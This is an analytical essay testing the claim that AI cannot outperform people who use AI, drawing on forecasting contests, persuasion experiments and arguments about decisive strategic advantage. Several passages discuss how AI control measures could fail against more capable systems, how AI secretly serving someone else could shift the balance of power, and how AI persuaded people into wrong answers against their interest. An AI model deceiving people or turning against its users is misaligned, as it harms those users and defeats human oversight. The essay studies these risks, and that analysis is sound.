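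The reply answers the point about evolution, but it makes the original claim less reassuring. If new information can reduce the error, an AI that finds information people have missed could outperform them until they find it too. People may catch up quickly by using the AI themselves, but that depends on their access to it, not on any limit to its abilities.

### The charge of triviality

The claim that AI cannot outdo people who use AI can seem true by definition, because people who can freely copy the AI under test never have to do worse than it. A child who copied a chess engine's moves would beat the world champion. On this reading, the claim would be true of both a pocket calculator and a superintelligence, so we cannot use it to judge whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

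Copying also gives people very little power. The child who copies a chess engine's moves has no influence on the game, and would lose if somebody programmed the engine to lose. People who followed an AI's advice on everything would match its results only because the AI was making all their decisions. This is one of the outcomes that people who worry about losing control to AI want to avoid.

This argument can become circular. People who match an AI by using it are as powerful as the AI only if they control it, so their power cannot be a reason to expect that they will control it.

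However, Narayanan and Kapoor probably meant that people would contribute something of their own. They treat chess as an exception, a game in which the human half of a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". If copying the engine counted as keeping up with it, chess would not be an exception, because a person with an engine can play exactly as well as the engine. Their prediction about forecasting is bolder because it gives people only "simple automated tools", so they could not win by copying the AI under test.

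The sentence about intelligence could therefore stand for several claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | Which AI people have | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People can match AI | The AI under test, which they may copy | Nothing, if copying is free and instant |
| People with AI do better than AI alone | The AI under test | AI alone doing as well or better |
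| People with weaker tools can keep up | Simpler or older AI | AI alone being clearly ahead |
| People can stay in charge of AI | Any | People being unable to stop or redirect it |

The evidence is mixed on whether people using AI do better than the AI alone, but in Goh's trial, doctors using GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone on written cases, where speed mattered little. This counts against the view that people using AI fall behind the AI alone only in tasks that need great speed, at least given how people use AI in practice.

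### The power to refuse

The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who can direct an AI, refuse its advice or replace it have power over what happens, even if they don't improve on its answers. Similarly, a crane operator decides where a steel beam goes while supplying almost none of the force that lifts it.

A person who can refuse an AI's decisions may rarely need to. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 investments for a company, of which 999 earn $1,000 each and one loses $10 million. A manager who blocked only the bad investment would accept 99.9% of the AI's decisions and still turn a loss of about $9 million into a gain of about $1 million. How often people defer is therefore a poor measure of their power. But the manager would have to spot one bad decision among a thousand, and it gets harder to override the AI correctly as its mistakes become rarer.

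The right to refuse can also become a formality. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's approval, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and one who did so today against the government's wishes would probably cause a crisis and lose. A company's board also approves most of what its chief executive proposes, but it has much more real power than a monarch because it can dismiss the chief executive, and sometimes does.

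For AI, this power depends on what people could do without it. A hospital that can switch to a rival's diagnostic AI next week is in a strong position, but one that has only one supplier and whose doctors can no longer diagnose patients themselves may have to accept whatever that supplier offers. Narayanan describes a similar danger for individuals, the "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered, lose what little skill they had, and need the AI even more. He recommends mastering a task before using AI for it.

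Refusing works only if the AI complies or people can make it stop. The AI Futures Project thinks control measures are useful while AI is close to the human level but will fail against something much more capable. It compares this to computer security, where a good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. An organisation facing such an opponent also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, which is why the group puts so much weight on alignment.

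Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress in AI also helps people detect deception. Defenders can examine the inner workings of an AI, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable ones. This version of the rising-baseline argument avoids circularity, because people begin with AI they already control and use it to control the next one. It is most convincing if each new AI is only slightly more capable than the last, because after a large jump the older systems may be too weak to supervise the new one.

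### How the claim has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor kept the comparison between people and AI in their September 2025 guide, which restated their view. They wrote that advances in AI can improve "both sides" of the comparison, and they still treated superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. But they left the comparison out when they summed up their thesis, which was that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that this gives society many chances to intervene.

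They called that thesis "almost tautological" for people who share their view of how technology affects society. They were describing this broader account, not the rising-baseline argument, which compares AI with people using it. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI became able to improve itself repeatedly.

By July 2026, Narayanan was describing a "race" between people with AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win it, but only through hard work and good policy. People can also lose a race, so this is a considerable change from 2025, when he and Kapoor denied that AI could usefully count as more intelligent than people using it. The change is partly one of emphasis, since the original essay already argued both that people could remain in control and that they should.

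Narayanan now also stresses that people's gains from AI are not automatic. He calls what AI can do alone the floor and what people can do with its help the ceiling. The ceiling rises only if people work at it, and he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working with AI. Few workers have that much time to spare, so the baseline for an AI researcher at Princeton may rise much faster than the baseline for an ordinary office worker.

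He calls his goal "co-superintelligence". Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, also use the term in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They recommend building AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them. They consider this goal safer and more achievable, but developers could still choose the other one.

The newest restatement relies even less on comparing AI with people using AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and listed four theses behind it. They consider AI a transformative technology, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society needs many defences besides alignment. None of the four theses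 makes the comparison. They have not renounced the idea, and an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show, a *New York Times* podcast, featured Narayanan and took its title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), from the argument's opening claim.

The four theses could all be true even if AI alone outperformed people using it. A hospital might take ten years to adopt an AI that diagnoses better than any doctor with a computer. But one laboratory or army could still open a decisive gap by adopting AI much faster. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users to determine the pace.

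Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the strongest sceptical arguments are only about how fast and how much AI will transform the world, not about the direction of change. He counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. This description fits the 2026 theses well but the 2025 claim less well, because if AI could never be more capable than people using it, no gap between them would open, even slowly.

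The November announcement also gives a different reason to think people will remain important. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This reason depends on AI still being weak at open-ended work, so people would become less necessary as AI improved. It is therefore separate from the rising-baseline argument, which holds that better AI makes people more capable.

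## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that help test whether people are already near the limits set by irreducible error. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They thought this was particularly true of teams, and especially of people with "simple automated tools". They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

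The wording specifies the human baseline better than most definitions of superintelligence do, but it leaves open how large a lead would be meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor were also unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If AI won only because people's probabilities were slightly too extreme, a spreadsheet, which is surely a simple automated tool, could correct the human forecasts.

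Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, disagreed with the forecasting prediction, which they took to cover at least ten years. They gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI by the end of November 2026. They would accept as proof either AI beating superforecasters who had no AI, or AI beating a platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions.

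### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, uses an adjusted version of this score. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models, searches for news and breaks each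 question into smaller ones. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. It ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

A small test can miss a real gap between two forecasters, so finding no difference does not show that they are equal. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

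The human forecasts in this comparison are also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that 39 superforecasters each gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these people worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection has some support from a randomised trial in which teams of forecasters beat individuals.

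ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, so its baseline is a crowd, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly thinking of teams. It matters less that the superforecasters didn't update their forecasts, because AI systems also give only one forecast on each market question, and people who could revise theirs a week later would have an extra week of news.

The comparison is also difficult because the newer AI systems and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions, as Good Judgment's Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. ForecastBench tries to correct for this. On market questions, it subtracts the market's own error, so forecasters get credit only for improving on the market price. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' particular mix of questions had skewed their score and found almost no effect. But markets may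 have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now have better AI. If so, today's systems would have to improve on more accurate prices than the superforecasters did, which would make the comparison unfair to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from a repeat of the old format and wants a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their answers.

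### Metaculus professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest in which people and AI bots answer the same questions. It chooses ten people with excellent forecasting records, whom it calls Pros. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each of 99 questions and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

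Metaculus combined each side's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, to avoid picking bots that had just been lucky on the 99. The Pros are trained humans and work much more like a team than the people in ForecastBench did, though Hatch objects that they are not certified superforecasters.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The first two columns of the table give each season's results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column translates them into a simple case.

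| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 60% to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The bots made almost all of this progress between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer result is nearly an exact tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a modest lead for either side could have gone undetected.

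An average score can also hide how the two sides differ. In spring, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This scoring rule gives great weight to surprises. If the bots give 4% to something that happens and the Pros give 2%, the bots gain 69 points. To make up those points, the Pros would need about 14 questions on which they gave 63% and the bots 60% to events that happened. Someone who wanted good forecasts on ordinary questions might therefore have preferred the Pros.

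In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. By summer only four did, so the best bot would have placed fifth, ahead of the other six Pros. Combining the bots' forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel out. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while a team of ten bots scored −1.25. But adding weaker bots eventually lowers the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

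AI has done better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. Bots held five of the top ten places in August, and AI systems took the top two in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before. But the forecaster Robert de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. Four Pros also still beat every bot in the summer comparison.

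The prediction is about geopolitics, but all of these contests also cover other subjects. The Metaculus questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver and what American petrol would cost. In spring the bot team scored 3.47 on numerical questions, ahead of the Pros, but −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for election questions. The samples were small, so this is only weak evidence that the bots' overall score overstates how well they forecast elections.

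### Forecasters who already use AI

Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, according to de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. Metaculus's published rules for its spring contest do not ban this. At least some Pros may therefore have been people equipped with AI, though nobody outside the contest can tell how much AI they used or which models.

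Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about forecasters with only simple automated tools, and a leading language model that reads hundreds of news articles is not a simple tool. If the Pros relied on such models, their tie with the bots overstates how well they would do under the terms of the prediction. The tie would still be evidence about the rising-baseline argument, because people with strong AI would have kept level with AI working alone. It would not show complementarity, though, because the contest did not test the Pros and their AI separately.

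De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is speed. He says it can do a week of his research in half an hour, and one bot read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed irrelevant to most tasks because few require fast reactions. But speed also determines how much research a forecaster can do in three days. Forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time to check everything, so faster research can make forecasts more accurate even when nobody needs the answer quickly.

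### The market price as the baseline

A prediction market lets people bet on events, and its prices serve as forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 36 cents, traders collectively give the candidate about a 36% chance. Traders can use any tools, including AI, so the price is probably the best available forecast from an institution of people equipped with AI.

Dominus compared 527 entries on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running 527 tests, because that many tests would produce some winners by chance. The entries cover more than two years of AI models, so the lack of a clear winner is more informative than the large number of losers.

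Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close, and each beat the market on an ordinary statistical test. Dominus argues that this test is fair for them because others had singled them out before the analysis. If so, one AI and one group of people each have a small lead over the market, and nobody has shown a difference between the two.

The test was also slightly harder than it sounds, because ForecastBench showed both people and AI a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due but scored them against the price on the due date. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one.

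Many AI systems would have done better by copying the older price they were given. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The test's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The models departed too often from a more accurate forecast, as the doctors in Goh's trial did with GPT-4. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, so both improved on the price they saw.

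Human forecasters may do better than AI in areas they know well. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. They were right, but going from 92% to 100% on one correct forecast improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. A forecaster who says 100% also risks the worst possible score, so one success is weak evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

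### How much better could forecasts get?

If the best people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off at about the same accuracy or slightly above it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting closely, puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he estimated the limit on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100.

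He made three estimates, each based on an earlier improvement. The first assumes that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistical models. The second uses the lead of Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters. The third uses the lead of chess engines over human champions, now more than two pawns. He then asked what probability each AI would give, on average, to an event that the market puts at 50% and that does happen.

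| Basis of the estimate | Best possible score | AI's average forecast for events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines over champions | 85 | 62% |

The improvement from 50% to 54% is more significant than it looks because 54% is an average that includes events the AI thought unlikely. Suppose the market gives each of 1,000 events a 50% chance, and a better forecaster can sort them into 500 with a 64% chance and 500 with a 36% chance. Of the 500 events that happen, 320 will come from the first group and 180 from the second. The forecaster's average probability for those 500 events is (320 × 64% + 180 × 36%) ÷ 500, or about 54%.

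If a well-calibrated forecaster raises half the probabilities from 50% by *d* and lowers the other half by *d*, the average forecast for events that happen is 0.5 + 2*d*². An average of 54% requires a *d* of about 14 percentage points, and 62% requires about 24. A trader who could reliably find events with a 64% chance priced at 50 cents would make an average profit of 14 cents per contract, or 28%, until the price adjusted. Even Alexander's lowest estimate would be a meaningful lead for someone who can act on many such forecasts.

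Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting has a low ceiling. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Their model for American football used little more than which team was at home and how many games each side had won. If traders with money at stake can barely improve on such a model, most of the remaining error may be chance.

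Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping what teams spend on players. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved its predictions, and switching from the improved model to the market brought a further gain half as large. He thinks this is a large gain for something so unpredictable. World events also seem easier to predict than football. Compared with always answering 50%, the best forecasters improve the Brier score by about 0.13 on Metaculus questions, most of them geopolitical, while the markets in the football study improved it by only 0.04.

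Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They repeated the analysis for games between teams with winning and losing records, whose results should be easier to predict, and the market still had only a small advantage. Alexander also had an AI repeat the study with data from today's much larger markets. The AI found almost no progress since 2010, which would support Reeves, but Alexander could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

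Two methods can score almost the same because they lack the same information, even when much better forecasts are possible. For example, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, Claude settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who had seen the laboratory's unreleased models in the summer might have given a much higher probability, so the low forecast need not reflect irreducible error.

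Alexander calls his calculations rough, and he guessed some of the inputs, so they are more useful for showing what a ceiling would mean in practice than for locating it. The Metaculus scores don't yet show where the ceiling is either, because bots and Pros should be about tied at this point whether or not people are near it. The bots' scores against the Pros should stay close to zero if people are near the ceiling, and soon rise well above zero if they are not.

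### The forecasting prediction so far

The prediction has not failed clearly against any of these baselines, but it looks much weaker against some than others.

| Human baseline | Best evidence | State of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical professional | Best bot above six of ten Pros | In serious doubt |
| Best individuals | Four Pros above every bot, but AI won the Metaculus Cup | Undecided |
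| Crowd of superforecasters | No significant difference on ForecastBench | Holding, against forecasts from 2024 |
| Team of professionals, possibly with AI | Bot team at −0.26 | Holding, with no clear leader |
| Prediction market | No AI clearly ahead after correction | Holding |

Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on teams, so the fourth result matters most to their argument. They can fairly say that AI has not yet meaningfully outperformed a team of trained people. But the bots gained nearly 20 points on the Pros in about a year, and a prediction that covers a decade should not depend on the next one or two contests.

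Ren and Khoja set an earlier deadline, which has now passed. The best bots probably outperform most trained people working without AI, but the evidence does not clearly meet either of Ren and Khoja's tests. AI has matched superforecasters but has not been shown to beat them, and no AI has clearly beaten market prices on ForecastBench. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, but the evidence for "equal" is much better than the evidence for "beat".

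AI may also do worse on conditional questions, which decision-makers care about more. These ask how one event would affect another, such as whether a new policing law would reduce crime. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test.

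### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. This leaves open the possibility that AI could change opinions better than people can. They criticised existing tests for asking too little of participants. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so persuading them to do so is poor evidence that AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

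*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average across early studies. The difference was only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. But results varied greatly with the AI model, the topic and whether the persuasion took place in a conversation. An average over old and new models therefore gives little idea of how persuasive the best current AI would be.

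#### Against professional persuaders

Newer experiments have used much stronger human baselines. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people, elite competitive debaters or professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. AI had nearly twice that effect, moving attitudes 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

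AI's effect was nearly double that of the professionals, which suggests that professionals were not near the limit of what anyone can achieve by persuasion. However, the conversations were written, whereas canvassers usually talk to people and can respond to a hesitation or a frown. The study therefore gives less evidence about how AI would compare with them on a doorstep.

A change in attitude also need not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and donate to charity, but its effects on their attitudes did not correlate with its effects on their behaviour. Eight strategies designed to produce action were all more effective at doing so than the strategy that changed attitudes most.

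The 5.9-point lead over canvassers is therefore a poor guide to how well AI would get people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this directly in a further experiment, in which AI and the same firm's canvassers asked people to donate real money, and AI again had the advantage. This is the best evidence so far that AI can outperform professionals at getting people to do something that costs them money.

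#### Acts against self-interest

Giving to charity costs money, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not count it as acting against self-interest in the sense they meant, because donors may be glad they gave. By that standard, the donation experiment is not evidence against the prediction.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz with rewards for correct answers while a persuader argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders were amateurs with a financial incentive to succeed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than they were, even when it argued for wrong answers, and following its wrong advice lowered people's scores.

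These people acted against their interest, but only because they thought the answer was right. If the prediction covers only persuading people to knowingly harm themselves, the quiz doesn't test it. But that reading leaves out most fraud, because someone who sends their savings to a fake investment company expects to make money. If deception counts, the quiz is evidence against the prediction, although the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not professional con artists.

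A proper test would compare AI with successful fraudsters at persuading people to make a serious sacrifice. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve such a test, so experiments may never settle the prediction in its most important form. Records of real frauds could help, but investigators would need to know how many people each fraudster approached as well as how many gave in.

AI could also do more harm without being more persuasive in any one conversation. Suppose a fraudster speaks to ten people a day and deceives one in a hundred, which is one victim every ten days. An AI with the same success rate that holds 100,000 conversations a day would deceive 1,000 people daily. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still be correct if persuasion is compared per conversation, but a comparison at equal cost would put AI far ahead.

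Both sides of such a conversation can also use AI. A canvasser who copied the AI's messages would be as persuasive as the AI in a written exchange. The target could ask another AI whether an investment looked like a scam and, if the advice was good, follow it without having to out-argue the fraudster. This protects the target only if they ask before sending the money.

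## When a decisive gap could open against people who have AI

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A fraudster whose AI deceives 1,000 people a day does great harm but does not meet this standard. Some writers on AI races have a lower standard in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", which could leave a rival country independent but unable to win a war.

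Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opponent, and for AI the relevant opponent is the rest of the world with its own AI. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. A single modern warship could have beaten any fleet then, but many navies now have several. Similarly, today's best AI would have given its owner enormous power in 2010, but in 2026 its owner faces rivals whose AI is only a few months older.

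A team could become far more productive and still be small compared with the rest of the world. In a 2014 discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, readers considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output. It would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the total at the time. This also assumes that nobody else improves. If AI made everyone else ten times as productive, the team would need another tenfold gain to keep the same share. Leading AI companies now have much more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller multiple to reach that share.

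A group could dominate the world without outproducing it, by stealing or fighting. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take everyone else's. He was more worried about sudden changes. If AI research ability quickly became the most valuable resource, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%.

The rest of the world may also fail to act together. In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards under Cortés, and later a few hundred under Pizarro, conquered empires of millions with the help of diseases and of local groups that expected to benefit from joining them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, commented that an AI could similarly prevail by advising one side in a war between people. Adding up everyone's AI overstates the strength of the human side if its members are fighting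 one another.

People who have AI could fall behind if they get it late, it serves someone else, they slow it down, or their institutions cannot use what it finds.

### Getting AI late

People can copy an AI's answers only if they have access to it. The access lag is the time between when an AI capability first exists and when a given group of people can use it. A commenter on Grace's guide gave an example from chess, in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the older engine Rybka, lost 3.5–0.5 to a newer engine, Stockfish 5, playing alone. Stockfish was rated 240 points above Rybka, so the standard rating formula predicts a score of about 3.2 out of 4 for Stockfish against Rybka alone. Four games are a very small sample, but there is no sign in them that Naroditsky made up for his older engine.

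The faster AI improves, the further behind people fall when they get it late. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In a simple model, people who always get AI six months late trail by a steady 7 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the gap would grow to 14 points over the next six months and then stay there.

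Real lags vary. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five months behind the trend for the best models when it came out in July 2026. It scored 157.3, while the trend stood at 163.4. Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April, was about 15 months behind. These figures use public release dates, so they leave out any time when only a laboratory's staff could use a model.

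Progress may also be speeding up. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about 6 points above the trend. That is roughly at the top of the range Epoch expected for 90% of new leading models, so the model could still be an unusually good one on the old trend.

Index points do not measure power, so a 7-point gap could mean a small or large practical advantage. If we could measure capability directly and it doubled every year, the leader would always be 1.41 times as capable as people six months behind. Exponential growth would therefore not widen the leader's relative advantage.

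The leader does pull further ahead if the growth rate itself keeps rising. One formula for such growth makes capability proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinity. With a lag of *L*, the leader's capability divided by the followers' is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*). For a lag of six months, this gives:

| Time left until *T* | Leader's capability compared with the followers' |
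|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| About 5 weeks | 6 times |

To keep the ratio at 1.25, the followers would have to cut their lag from six months to about nine days by the last row. The model only illustrates how a delay that is harmless today could become dangerous without getting any longer. Nothing can grow to infinity, and nobody knows whether AI will follow such a curve even for a while.

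Narayanan replies that having the best model early matters much less than learning to use it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he compares AI to electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came from rebuilding factories around assembly lines, which took 40 years. He rejects the idea that the first country to reach an AI milestone will collect the economic rewards. His team also found that AI agents had become far more capable in about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

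If it takes decades to reorganise an economy around AI, a six-month lead will make little difference to most firms. The argument is weaker for AI laboratories, which don't have to wait for anyone to rebuild a factory. The AI Futures Project points out that they are lightly regulated, very good at using AI and already quick to adopt their own latest models.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND, models how a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence could become lasting economic dominance. According to a summary of the report, competition may fail to close the gap even without runaway growth in AI (an "intelligence explosion"). The model covers the incomes of two blocs and leaves out alliances and military power, so it cannot show that the richer bloc would prevail over the other.

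### Who could use the best models in 2026

An access lag arose in 2026 when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to about 50 partners so that they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

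The public lag was about two months, or a little over 2 points on Epoch's trend. It was meant to protect people outside the laboratory, and it may have done so because attackers also had to wait. A lag can strengthen the human side if the people who get AI first use it to defend everyone else.

The US government caused the next interruption. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-citizen staff. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect at once. The department lifted it on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6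 to vetted partners at first.

Users who lost access to one company's best model for nineteen days fell behind by less than a point on Epoch's trend, and they could use other models in the meantime. But a hospital in Paris or a bank in Tokyo had no say in the decision and could not have known how long the loss of access would last. The rising-baseline argument requires that people will have good AI, and for most of the world this depends on a few American companies and one government.

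Some restrictions now apply only to particular skills. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos, while Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and Fable 74.6%, so ordinary users lose almost nothing in that area. The safeguards are a much greater limitation for people who need help with advanced cybersecurity or biology, who must apply for access if they think they have a good reason.

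Staff at AI labs can use new models before everyone else. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher began to rise steeply in late July 2026, from about $150 a day, and reached about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the rise began when employees gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for at most about six weeks before the public did. If progress is steady, this is a small lead, but lab staff are the people best placed to extend it, because they can use the model to build the next one.

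The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has proposed reversing this arrangement. In a comment that Willison reproduced in June, he suggested that the laboratory with the top model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing and avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. It would narrow the gap, but a second laboratory could still advance the frontier by using the top model to build a better one, and the two might then take turns in the lead. Howard himself would prefer to open AI's self-improvement to as many people as possible rather than slow it.

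### AI that serves someone else

AI strengthens people only if it serves them. Suppose people have 80 units of AI capacity and a hostile AI has 20. If 30 of the people's units secretly work for the hostile AI, the balance becomes 50 to 50, because each of those units is subtracted from one side and added to the other. Many units could fail at once because millions of users run copies of the same few models. A hidden fault in one model, or a dishonest developer, could turn a large share of the world's AI against its users.

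Loyal AI must also be about as good at gaining influence as disloyal AI. Paul Christiano named this condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Unaligned AI pursues aims that people do not share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. To do this, people need aligned AI that is roughly as capable. If an unaligned AI with a tenth of the world's wealth invested in chip factories, people with the other nine-tenths could do the same and keep their share.

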